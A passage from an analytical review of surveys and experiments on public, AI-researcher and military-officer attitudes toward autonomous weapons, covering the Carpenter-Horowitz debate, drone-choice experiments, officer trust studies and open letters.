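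People in every country liked the last of these least. They also preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones, and their support fell as the machine took over more of the decision. Jungherr and his co-authors describe the public as "conditionally permissive" about military AI in general, with most of its unease about fully autonomous lethal force.

They also asked whether people rejected lethal autonomy on principle, for example because machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Those who did were more likely to reject the fully autonomous system, but their overall support across the six uses was not broadly lower. This suggests that many people with a moral objection oppose lethal autonomous weapons specifically rather than all military AI.

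The strongest predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a hawkish view of military force. Unexpectedly, people who saw more risks in AI were also more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see military AI as a strategic necessity, which is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it. The survey also left out Russia, India, Israel, Turkey, South Korea and Ukraine, where the answers would be especially interesting.

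The fieldwork took place before the war in Iran and the strike on the school in Minab. Opinion may have shifted in either direction since then, because the war showed both how the software could help an army and what could go wrong.

### Horowitz's experiment

Horowitz, then at the University of Pennsylvania, thought Carpenter had asked about autonomous weapons "in a vacuum". Governments would argue for such weapons by pointing to a threat or a benefit. So he gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different information before asking for their views.

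A baseline group answered a question like Carpenter's without any added context. In this group, 48 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Horowitz used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach, so the figures do not represent the country. The result was still broadly similar to Carpenter's, with more people against than in favour.

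Other groups read scenarios about either the use or the development of the weapons. In the scenarios about use, the weapons protected American troops from attack, and Horowitz varied whether they were more effective than the alternatives or no more effective. In the scenarios about development, foreign countries or armed groups were working on the weapons themselves. Support rose significantly when the weapons would protect troops and when others were developing them.

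Neither Horowitz nor Carpenter gave the size of each increase in their later exchange. Carpenter wrote that 50 per cent of people remained strongly opposed even after reading that the weapons were both necessary and effective. That is hard to reconcile with a baseline in which only 48 per cent were opposed at all, so the two figures may come from different questions. Carpenter's figure still suggests that many people remained opposed. Horowitz sometimes stated his finding more strongly. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes him telling students that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries have the technology.

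Gallup's 2025 poll gives a rough idea of how much rivals affect public opinion. Americans' support for autonomous weapons rose from 39 to 53 per cent when the question supposed that other countries would develop them first, as Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) also reported.

The totals don't show how many people abandoned a firm moral objection. Support rose by about 14 percentage points, but 13 per cent of the sample had been neither for nor against. If all of them moved into support, only about 1 per cent of the sample had to come from the opponents. The new supporters were probably a mixture of undecided people and former opponents. The same uncertainty applies to Horowitz's baseline group, 15 per cent of whom were unsure.

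The scenario about rivals also weakens the case for a treaty less than it first appears to. Respondents had to judge what a country should do if others are already building the weapons, which is the situation a treaty is supposed to prevent. Someone could support building the weapons in that situation and still want a treaty that bans them.

### Conscience or persuasion?

Horowitz concluded that it was "too early to argue" that autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause because of public opposition. Carpenter objected on the international affairs blog Duck of Minerva. She accepted that context can change people's answers, but thought this was not evidence about their conscience.

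In her reply to Horowitz, Carpenter wrote that his questions asked people "to turn their consciences off long enough to answer". She drew a comparison with torture. More people approve of torture when a question describes a ticking bomb and assumes that torture will find it. Yet most Americans opposed torture throughout the Bush administration, even when pollsters used scenarios favourable to it. Carpenter argued that a conscience is supposed to restrain people when breaking a rule would be useful, and that researchers should measure it by asking a plain question and letting people explain themselves.

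In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly. He had tested whether opinion was stable and found that it was not. He also doubted that a plain question is possible. Someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones, and a question about autonomous weapons alone will count that person as an opponent of autonomy. Since few Americans had thought about the subject, many answers might be what political scientists call "non-attitudes", made up on the spot for a pollster. Asking people for their reasons would not necessarily help, since moral feelings can be hard to put into words.

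Horowitz seems right that Carpenter's question was not neutral either. It emphasised the absence of a human and did not mention any purpose for the weapons. But the comments she collected suggest that at least some respondents held real opinions. Some said that a machine has no empathy, or cannot tell children from fighters, and philosophers and lawyers give the same reasons.

Carpenter also complained that the experiment was one-sided. Participants read that the weapons would save soldiers, but no scenario had the weapons malfunctioning or killing civilians, which her own respondents had worried about. Horowitz replied that some groups had read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He had left out anything worse because her survey had already shown that people were opposed, and he wanted to see whether good news could change their minds. He expected bad news to increase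 opposition.

That is a reasonable way to test how firm opposition is, but a poor way to predict what would happen in a public debate, where campaigners would describe dead civilians while the government described rescued soldiers. Later experiments have also included the risks. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes one in which people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about targeting risks.

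Carpenter tried to strengthen her point with a study of nuclear weapons by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, which had inspired Horowitz. It found that many Americans were willing to use a nuclear weapon if it worked better than a conventional one. Carpenter claimed that the study had not measured the effect of civilian deaths, but a reader pointed out that it had. In one scenario, a nuclear strike would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians and a conventional strike 100, and 39 per cent of respondents still preferred the nuclear strike. This correction helps Horowitz because it suggests that many people will set aside even a famous taboo when they think it would be effective.

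Carpenter and Horowitz disagree more deeply about what counts as a moral reason. Carpenter treated troop protection as a practical interest that competes with conscience. Horowitz answered that nothing in the Martens Clause excludes moral judgements that weigh good and bad consequences. Horowitz has the better argument, because a parent who wants a machine to take a soldier's place in a minefield is still thinking morally.

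But the Martens Clause protects civilians and combatants on every side, and Horowitz's scenario mentioned only American troops. A respondent who approved of the weapons to protect those troops had not considered the people they would be used against. The experiment therefore weakens the claim that Americans had a settled objection to autonomous weapons, but it does not show that they would accept the weapons after considering everyone affected. Horowitz's caution about the clause was justified, and the same caution applies to using his results to argue that the public conscience permits the weapons.

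### What the questions left out

The Ipsos and YouGov polls do not show which weapons people had in mind when they objected to ones that attack "without human intervention". That phrase covers both a ship's gun firing at missiles and an aircraft hunting for soldiers in a town. Someone who objected to the aircraft might not have objected to the gun, but neither poll gave them a way to say so.

The wording of these polls limits what they can show about whether lay publics hold more nuanced views than states express in negotiations. Most governments that want a treaty favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, but YouGov's respondents could only say whether or not they wanted a ban. The nine-country survey was more detailed, separating lethal from non-lethal uses and recommendations from autonomous attacks. But it did not ask whether a weapon may attack people as well as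 equipment, how long it may search, or whether someone must be able to call it off, all of which diplomats spent years discussing.

Horowitz's respondents changed their answers when they learned that the weapons would save lives. This shows that people respond to circumstances, but they might simply agree with whatever they have just read rather than hold nuanced views. If so, they should also respond to things that should not matter, yet Carpenter found that a frightening name for the weapons made little difference to her respondents. The two samples were different and the comparison is rough, but it is some reason to think that people were paying attention to what the weapons would do.

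## Experiments on error, responsibility and dignity

Carpenter complained that nobody in Horowitz's 2016 experiment read about autonomous weapons making mistakes or killing civilians. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, mainly varied the risk to civilians. They also tested two other common objections, that nobody would be responsible for a wrongful killing and that death by machine violates human dignity. The risk of mistakes affected Americans' answers far more than either objection did.

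### One village, two drones

In June 2022 the team surveyed 999 American adults on Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants imagined that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group, in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a training camp in a nearby village. The commander could attack it with a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot would decide what to hit, or with an autonomous drone, whose computer program would decide "without further human input". Both would keep the troops out of danger, but either might hit civilians by mistake.

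The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups. The control group read nothing more, while the other four read what data from previous operations showed about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. In two of these groups, the risk was the same for both drones. In the other two, it was higher for the remote-controlled drone, modestly in one and substantially in the other. One of the equal-risk groups also read that military officers were responsible for minimising the risk and would have to answer for any unlawful killing of civilians.

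Everyone then said which drone the commander should use. They could answer "neither", but those who did then had to pick a drone. The counts below follow from the team's published odds ratios and group sizes.

| What the group read | Participants | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing about relative risk | 216 | 16 (7%) |
| Equal risk | 202 | 28 (14%) |
| Equal risk, with accountable officers | 189 | 31 (16%) |
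| Remote-controlled drone modestly riskier | 188 | 117 (62%) |
| Remote-controlled drone substantially riskier | 204 | 137 (67%) |

When an autonomous drone was no more likely to make a mistake than one with a human pilot, 86 per cent of participants preferred the human-piloted drone. Most preferred the autonomous drone when it was modestly less likely to make a mistake.

### Working out the effect and its margin of error

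Of the people who read that the remote-controlled drone was modestly riskier, 62 per cent chose the autonomous drone, compared with 14 per cent of those who read that the risks were equal. The difference, 48 percentage points, is the effect of the experimental treatment. Because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, the groups should have been alike on average in everything except what they read.

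The groups would not have been exactly alike, though, and one might by chance have contained a few more people who distrust computers. To see how much this could matter, we first calculate each group's standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who chose the autonomous drone and n is the number of people in the group. This gives about 3.5 percentage points for the group at 62 per cent and 2.4 points for the group at 14 per cent. The standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 2.4²), or about 4.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 per cent margin of error, about 8 points.

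The effect is 48 points, give or take 8. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated a range this way each time, about 95 per cent of the ranges would include the true effect. The margin allows only for chance, and a strange scenario or an unrepresentative sample could also make the result misleading.

The same calculation shows that some of the other differences in the table are much less certain. Reading that the risks were equal raised support for the autonomous drone by 6.5 points compared with the control group, with a margin of about 6. This increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people who had misremembered the risk figures, or when they weighted the sample to match the American population more closely. The 5-point difference between the last two groups has a margin of more than 9 points, so we can't tell whether a substantial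 advantage in accuracy persuades more people than a modest one.

### Why a modest difference in risk mattered so much

People seem to assume that autonomous weapons make more mistakes than remote-controlled ones. Another 300 Americans read the control group's scenario and estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target. Their average estimate was about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one. In the main experiment, most people in the control group who chose the human pilot cited concerns about such errors. One wrote, "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet."

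But this belief cannot explain most of the opposition. If people rejected the machine only because they thought it less accurate, far more than 14 per cent should have chosen it after reading that the risks were equal. Some may not have believed the figures, but among the 300 people who gave their own estimates, those who thought the risks roughly equal were also more likely to choose the human pilot.

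The most likely explanation is that most people prefer a human, but many only slightly. Someone with a slight preference for a human pilot and someone who would never accept a machine will make the same choice when the risks are equal. Their answers differ only when choosing the human would endanger more civilians. Because the groups were random, we can roughly treat them as the same people. About 14 per cent would choose the machine when the risks are equal, and another 48 per cent would switch to it for a modest gain in accuracy. A third would stay with the human even at substantially higher risk, although some of them may have misread the question or distrusted the data.

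The switch is larger than other research on computer decisions would suggest. Rosendorf and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred a human expert to an algorithm even when the expert was worse. Patients, for example, doubt that an algorithm can account for their unique circumstances. The participants were choosing for strangers in Nigeria, which may have made it easier to rely on an average error rate. People who lived in the village might have answered differently.

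The scenario may also have exaggerated the effect, because it gave people one number on which the drones differed and so made it obvious what they were supposed to consider. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter argued against Horowitz that people will set moral concerns aside "when invited to do so by an 'expert'". That objection is much weaker here, because the more accurate drone protected foreign civilians rather than American troops.

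### Accountable officers

Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths raised support for the autonomous drone by 2.5 points, with a margin of error of about 7, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 5 points to a rise of nearly 10. The team repeated the comparison with a larger sample and again found no significant effect.

This was a fairly weak test of whether people care about responsibility. The promise seems to have applied whichever drone the commander chose, so it could have reassured people equally about both drones. Some may also have doubted that an army would punish its own officers. The scenario involved only honest mistakes, whereas Sparrow's argument about a responsibility gap began with a machine that deliberately committed a war crime.

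In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone than for those caused by a remote-controlled one, and 55 per cent thought the same about moral responsibility. But people who thought so were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone, and only 8 of the 216 people in the main experiment's control group mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice. Most Americans seem to recognise the problem when asked about it, but it has little influence on which weapon they would use.

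### Is death by machine undignified?

The researchers couldn't vary dignity as they had varied risk, because the objection is supposed to apply to autonomous weapons however well they work. Instead, they contacted the participants again a month later and asked how far they agreed that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also described a plan for a machine to carry out executions in prisons, and asked whether it would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. The 836 people who replied each received a score from 1 to 6, the average of their three answers.

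People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but the link lost statistical significance when the team weighted the sample to match the population. It was also not significant among people who had read that the autonomous drone was more accurate, which suggests that many of those concerned about dignity would set that concern aside to spare civilians.

Even the remaining link is hard to interpret, because anyone who believes that only humans should kill humans already objects to autonomous weapons. A question about that belief therefore partly measures the attitude it is supposed to explain. It would have been better to ask only about dignity, and to do so before people chose a drone.

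In the survey of 1,037 people, which used more direct questions, 71 per cent saw no difference between the two drones in terms of human dignity, while 41 per cent thought that being killed by the computer program was less ethical. In the main experiment, nobody used the word "dignity" to explain their choice, but some expressed a moral objection. One person wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", and another that "Humans have compassion, computers don't."

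These answers are a problem for Sparrow, who had conceded that whether an autonomous weapon is disrespectful may depend on conventions about respect. Most of these Americans did not see death by autonomous drone as especially undignified. He could reply that both weapons in the survey were drones, and that people may think a missile fired by a distant pilot is already undignified. A comparison with a soldier on the ground might have produced a different answer. The evidence is better for a broader moral objection, that a machine should not decide to kill, than for one about the victim's dignity.

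That broader objection appears to influence people's choices. In an analysis of about 160 people from the same survey, respondents were more likely to prefer the autonomous drone if they believed that it would misidentify fewer people, that it was more likely to accomplish the mission, or that killing by a computer program would be more ethical. The sample is small, and people may adjust their opinions of a weapon to fit their general feeling about it.

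### The same questions in Brazil, Germany and China

The 2023 experiment had two limits. All the participants were American, and the enemy was a notorious terrorist group, which might have made people more willing to approve of almost any weapon. *Mind over Metal*, an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, addressed both. It appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in February 2026, according to *Dr. Ondřej Rosendorf*, his staff profile at IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. The team preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance so that they couldn't pick out the most striking results afterwards.

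Participants read different information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets and about whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. The second finding makes it less likely that the 2023 result depended on the enemy being Boko Haram. But most people would want to defeat either enemy, so the comparison does not show how they would react if their own country were the aggressor or if the enemy were a popular uprising.

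Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall than people in the other three countries, but they responded to risk in much the same way. As a hypothetical example, if information about a more accurate machine raised support from 20 to 60 per cent in Germany and from 35 to 75 per cent in China, the effect would be 40 points in both countries, but Chinese support would be 15 points higher with or without the information.

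Chinese support did not stand out like this in the 2018 Ipsos poll. Opposition was higher in China (60 per cent) than in the United States or Brazil (46 per cent), though the Chinese figure had swung widely between polls. More recently, Jungherr and colleagues found higher support for military AI in China and Taiwan than in the European countries they surveyed. Both 2026 studies therefore found relatively high support in China.

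The reason is less clear. Chinese respondents may be more optimistic about AI, or more reluctant to tell a stranger that they disapprove of a weapon their army might use. The second explanation would not apply to Taiwan, which is a democracy, but the results in the two places may have different causes.

### Views of AI and views of force

The nine-country survey of January 2026 can help assess the first explanation. Jungherr and his co-authors asked whether people judge military AI mainly by their views on AI, their views on military force, or their objections to machines that kill. They preregistered their main analysis. All respondents rated the same six uses of military AI, so the study was not an experiment.

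Views of AI's benefits had the strongest association with support for military AI. The researchers asked, for example, whether AI would bring economic growth and help governments manage crises. With the other measured factors held constant, each extra point on the seven-point scale of these views was associated with 0.45 more points of support. Each extra point of hawkishness, such as believing that war is sometimes necessary to protect the country's interests, was associated with 0.17 more points.

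For the average of all six uses, the coefficient for principled opposition to lethal autonomy was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. Jungherr and colleagues found that the objection mattered more for the fully autonomous system alone, but on a common scale the coefficient for AI's benefits was still about four times as large in magnitude (0.74 against −0.17).

About 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was among people within the same country. Differences in attitudes such as optimism about AI and hawkishness accounted for nearly half of the variation between countries. Greater optimism about AI may therefore partly explain China's higher support, though the survey can't establish that it is a cause.

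People who saw more benefits in AI were more supportive, but so were people who saw more risks in it and people with more confidence in the international order. Some of these links may arise because some respondents choose high numbers on every scale. That would explain the surprising result about risks without assuming that these respondents believe military AI is a strategic necessity.

The ratings are also higher than the earlier polls would suggest. The fully autonomous system's average rating was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). Yet 61 per cent of people in the 2018 Ipsos poll opposed autonomous weapons, and only 7 per cent of the control group in the 2023 experiment chose the autonomous drone.

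The questions were very different. The nine-country survey described a "defense system" attacking enemy units on a battlefield, which sounds more acceptable than a drone hunting insurgents in a village. Respondents also rated how appropriate the system was without being offered an alternative, whereas the 2023 experiment always offered a human pilot. Many people may find an autonomous weapon tolerable and still prefer a human to decide when one is available.

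### Experiments that vary human control

The most direct way to test whether people care about human control is to vary it and keep everything else the same. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments that did this with a representative sample of Americans. The experiments varied control from fully human to fully autonomous, then measured support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians.

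The level of autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was. This is surprising because the 300 Americans in the 2022 survey had estimated a much higher risk of error for the autonomous drone. The results may differ because those 300 people estimated the risk for both drones, which invited them to compare a human with a machine, while each of Zwald's participants may have read about only one system. A belief that appears only in side-by-side comparisons may still matter in the treaty debate, because that debate is largely about whether to replace human decisions with automated ones.

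Zwald and colleagues found that people blamed the operator less as the machine became more autonomous, and that this also reduced interpersonal trust, the trust people place in one another as opposed to confidence that a device will work. The finding about blame fits Sparrow's view that it is unfair to punish people for choices they did not control. People might still blame the commander or the manufacturer, so it doesn't show that the public would blame nobody. But it suggests a problem with having an operator formally approve a machine's decisions. The operator may be there partly so that someone is accountable, while the public blames that person less as the machine becomes more autonomous.

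Peace Research Center Prague's *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments* describes a 2022 article by the Prague team on how greater weapon autonomy affects approval of strikes that kill civilians, views of whether those strikes are ethical, and blame for the deaths. In that study the civilians had already died, whereas the team's 2023 experiment asked people to choose a weapon before anyone had been hurt. Both questions are relevant to law, which has to guide commanders before an attack and judge them afterwards.

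Not every experiment has found an aversion to autonomous weapons. Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, expected participants to be less willing to use them in a set of military scenarios, but participants tended to be more willing. This one result does not outweigh the others, but it is another reason to doubt that a single percentage can describe public opinion on these weapons.

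A scale from full human to full machine autonomy also leaves out much of what diplomats and scholars disagree about. An experiment could vary the search area, the time an operator has to review each strike or the ability to call off an attack, while holding expected civilian deaths constant. This would test whether people distinguish real from nominal control, which asking them to choose between a human pilot and a computer program cannot do.

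### From one strike to a treaty

Rosendorf and colleagues conclude from their 2023 experiment that if autonomous weapons turn out to be better than humans at telling civilians from fighters, "the public will support them", and restrictions may not last. They do not think this makes regulation pointless, since the technology may never become that good and some of the opposition is moral. They advise campaigners to combine moral arguments with arguments about accidents, because technical progress could undermine a campaign based only on accidents.

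The advice is sensible, but the prediction goes beyond the evidence. Participants were given an error rate as a fact. In a real war, the army would supply the figure and its critics would dispute it, as they have disputed the accuracy of target-recommendation software in Gaza. An average from previous operations might also be wrong for a new place or enemy. People who accept a more accurate weapon in a hypothetical scenario may be less willing to accept one when they have to trust a government's statistics.

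The sample is a smaller problem for the main result. University graduates made up 63 per cent of the participants, compared with 48 per cent of Americans, and independents were underrepresented. But the 48-point effect is so large, and held up so well in the team's further checks, that a more representative sample probably would not remove it. The small effects of equal risk and concern for dignity are less certain.

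The greatest difficulty is that nobody in the experiment had to choose a policy. The commander was going to attack, and even people who wanted neither drone had to pick one. Someone could prefer the more accurate drone for this strike and still want a treaty, because a treaty would also bind armies that test their weapons less carefully or care less about civilians.

*AI on the Battlefield?* uses a survey of 2,500 Americans to examine support for developing lethal autonomous weapons and support for international cooperation to address their risks. Studying both attitudes in the same people is a better basis for judging opinion on a treaty than asking whether they would choose a drone.

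Experiments on other weapons show that people remain averse to some weapons even when using them would do less harm. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 American adults about military strikes that varied randomly in the weapon used, the expected civilian casualties and the chance of success. Casualties influenced the answers most, but people also clearly preferred some weapons to others. They ranked cyber attacks and conventional strikes highest, then cluster munitions, with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at the bottom. They often supported a strike with a weapon they preferred over a more effective or less deadly strike with one they disliked.

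Allison and colleagues did not include autonomous weapons, so we don't know where they would rank. In the 2023 experiment, most people gave up their preference for a human pilot when the machine was modestly safer for civilians. This suggests that Americans are less averse to autonomous weapons than to chemical or nuclear ones, though participants faced different kinds of choices in the two experiments.

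## Surveys of AI researchers and military officers

Several groups can claim expertise on autonomous weapons, but in different subjects. Machine-learning researchers know how image-recognition software fails, military officers know how people choose targets under pressure, and lawyers and ethicists study when a killing is lawful or justified. An expert programmer may know no more about proportionality than a layperson. It therefore makes little sense to ask what "the experts" think about human control without specifying which ones. There is also much better evidence about the views of some groups than others.

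### The people who build AI

The most direct evidence on AI researchers comes from a survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues conducted in autumn 2019 and published in 2021. They surveyed people who had published papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and received 524 responses, a response rate of 17 per cent.

The respondents objected far more to autonomous weapons than to other military work. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics software. Opposition to work on military surveillance fell in between. When Zhang and colleagues asked opponents what they would do if their own employer took on such work, about three quarters said they would avoid the project, and about four in ten said they would resign or threaten to.

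Because the response rate was so low, the 58 per cent figure could be far from the share of all invited researchers who are strongly opposed. That share could be anywhere from about 10 per cent, if no non-respondents were strongly opposed, to about 93 per cent, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people with strong views on the ethics of AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about it.

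People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to their actions. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which at the time analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract, so a protest can work even if few people leave.

CSET's *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020) reports a survey of 160 AI professionals, of whom 38 per cent were positive about working on Pentagon AI projects and nearly 40 per cent were neutral. The title quotes two respondents' reasons for and against such work. The results fit Zhang's finding that most objections are to particular uses. But none of the projects CSET described was an autonomous weapon, and one of its battlefield examples was an augmented-reality headset for soldiers.

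*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger and more recent survey, which asked 4,260 people who had published AI papers what one thing worried them most about AI. They answered in mid-2024. Weapons were not among the fifteen most common categories of answer. The largest category was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent, and one of the answers in it mentioned armed forces. This is limited evidence of researchers' views on autonomous weapons, because someone could strongly oppose them and still worry more about misinformation or jobs. The response rate was also even lower than Zhang's. The paper reports that 7.6 per cent of those invited started the survey, but the answers it analysed came from only about 4 per cent.

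Neither survey repeated Zhang's question. Since 2019 Russia has invaded Ukraine, and OpenAI has signed an agreement with the Pentagon. Researchers may now be more willing to work on weapons, or more alarmed by them, but the 58 per cent figure predates both events and does not measure any change.

### American officers

Carpenter's 2013 poll probably included too few serving personnel to be very informative. Paul Lushenko, a lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, has since gathered better evidence. In October 2023 he surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. The military will draw its future generals and admirals from officers like these.

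Each officer in Lushenko's survey (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026) read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology. Nine features of the scenarios varied randomly and independently, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, and how many civilians it killed. This let Lushenko estimate how much each feature affected trust. He measured trust on a five-point scale, then converted the ratings to run from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

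| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---:|
| Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Collects intelligence | 0.68 |
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision | 0.59 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

The officers trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or purely manual operation. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and making a strike system fully autonomous lowered trust by 0.12, or about half a point on the original scale. One officer did not rule out a strike system with no human to hold accountable, but wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from it.

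Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. It was 0.31 lower when the technology killed the most civilians than when it killed two at most, more than three times the effect of full autonomy. The Americans who chose between two drones in the 2022 experiment also cared more about civilian casualties than about who made the decision. But Lushenko's comparison partly reflects his scenarios, in which the largest death toll was far higher than the smallest.

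The officers' trust did not differ significantly according to whether China, Russia or an American ally also had the technology. In some polls, Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons once rivals were developing them, but the findings may not conflict. Another country had the technology in every one of Lushenko's scenarios, so he did not test how officers would feel if only the United States had it. He also asked about trust, whereas the polls asked about support.

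In another experiment at the two colleges that month, Lushenko found that officers' support for AI-enhanced military technology can differ from their trust in it. He randomly varied whether AI helped with tactical or strategic decisions, and whether a human or a machine oversaw it. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), he reports that machine oversight of strategic decisions lowered both trust and support by more than 18 per cent compared with a baseline group. For tactical decisions under machine oversight, support was about 6.5 per cent higher than in the baseline group, and officers supported the technology more than they trusted it.

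Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept the kind of warfare their services are planning for. They may also think that a weapon they don't quite trust is better than none against a fast-moving enemy. So an officer may support fielding an autonomous weapon without being confident that it will work.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave his scenarios to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, especially those that contributed most to the mission. This may be because they are younger or have not yet had to rely on military equipment in a war. Lushenko also studied cadets with Sparrow, the philosopher who raised the responsibility gap, in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future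 War* (2024). Lushenko reports that these cadets too did not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely.

None of these samples represents the American military as a whole. Lushenko cites a study in which senior British officers weighed largely the same considerations, which makes it less likely that his results are specific to two American colleges. His results are still no evidence of what officers in Russia, China or Israel think.

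### Australian cadets

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports an early 2019 survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy about their willingness to deploy on a combat mission in a team that included robots. The more the robots could do by themselves, the less willing the cadets were.

Three per cent of respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a robot if a person controlled its every function, and 6 per cent were if it could perform some preprogrammed functions independently. If the robot could use force in a predefined area according to preprogrammed rules, 52 per cent were at least somewhat willing to deploy with it. Only 13 per cent were fully willing to deploy with a robot that met common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon.

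Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority would not deploy with this last robot, but in their own figures about 47 per cent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling (48 per cent in the army, 50 per cent in the air force and 42 per cent in the navy). They may have added the undecided cadets to this group, as they do in a note about the previous scenario. In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) also use survey data from the academy and describe cadets as open to autonomous systems under the right conditions, which seems the fairer description.

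A cadet might refuse to deploy because the robot could shoot its own side, yet have no moral objection to another unit using it. Such practical concerns seem to have mattered a great deal to the cadets. Over 86 per cent called the accuracy of targeting an important risk and 83 per cent said the same of safety, compared with 76 per cent for loss of human control and 59 per cent for accountability. American civilians in the drone experiments also seemed to care less about accountability than about mistakes.

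Between 83 and 89 per cent of the cadets thought it important that autonomous systems could reduce harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians, but fewer than 12 per cent said the same about enemy combatants. Galliott and Wyatt call this a warning sign and recommend more ethics training. The cadets' answer is not necessarily callous, because the law lets soldiers attack enemies who are still fighting. But the argument from dignity is mostly about enemy soldiers, and the cadets, who may one day command these weapons, gave little weight to reducing harm to them.

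### West Point cadets and bad advice

Officers who want human oversight also need to be able to do it well. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point the aircraft-identification task from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of automation bias, and compared them with 702 participants in that study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

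On the easier images, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of the rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those rounds include the ones in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and scores in the practice rounds.

Military education may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and had more experience of AI. They had also identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice, compared with the public's 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The adjustment allows for those scores, but a cadet who is good at recognising aircraft might be much easier to mislead about something less familiar.

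Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm about 45 per cent of the time. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to change.

### Open letters

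Open letters are better known than most of these surveys, but they are weaker evidence of what a profession thinks. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a letter calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". More than 4,000 AI and robotics researchers and many thousands of other people signed it.

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk, wrote to the states meeting in Geneva. They warned of a "third revolution in warfare" and asked governments to prevent an arms race and protect civilians. Many newspapers reported that they had called for a ban, although the letter does not use the word.

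In early 2026 a group of former American defence and intelligence officials wrote to Congress about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They wanted an investigation into the decision to call the company a supply-chain risk, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose vice president of policy was one of the signatories. A signatory could have objected to the government's treatment of a supplier without agreeing with Anthropic about autonomous weapons.

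The 2015 letter has four thousand signatures, but nobody knows how many researchers read it and decided not to sign. Those who disagreed with the letter had no way to say so, whereas Zhang's respondents could say that they supported work on the weapons. Signatures are also public, so some people may sign because colleagues they admire have done so, and others may not sign because their employer has military contracts.

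The 2015 letter did not define "offensive" or "meaningful human control", so its signatories may have understood it differently and wanted quite different rules.

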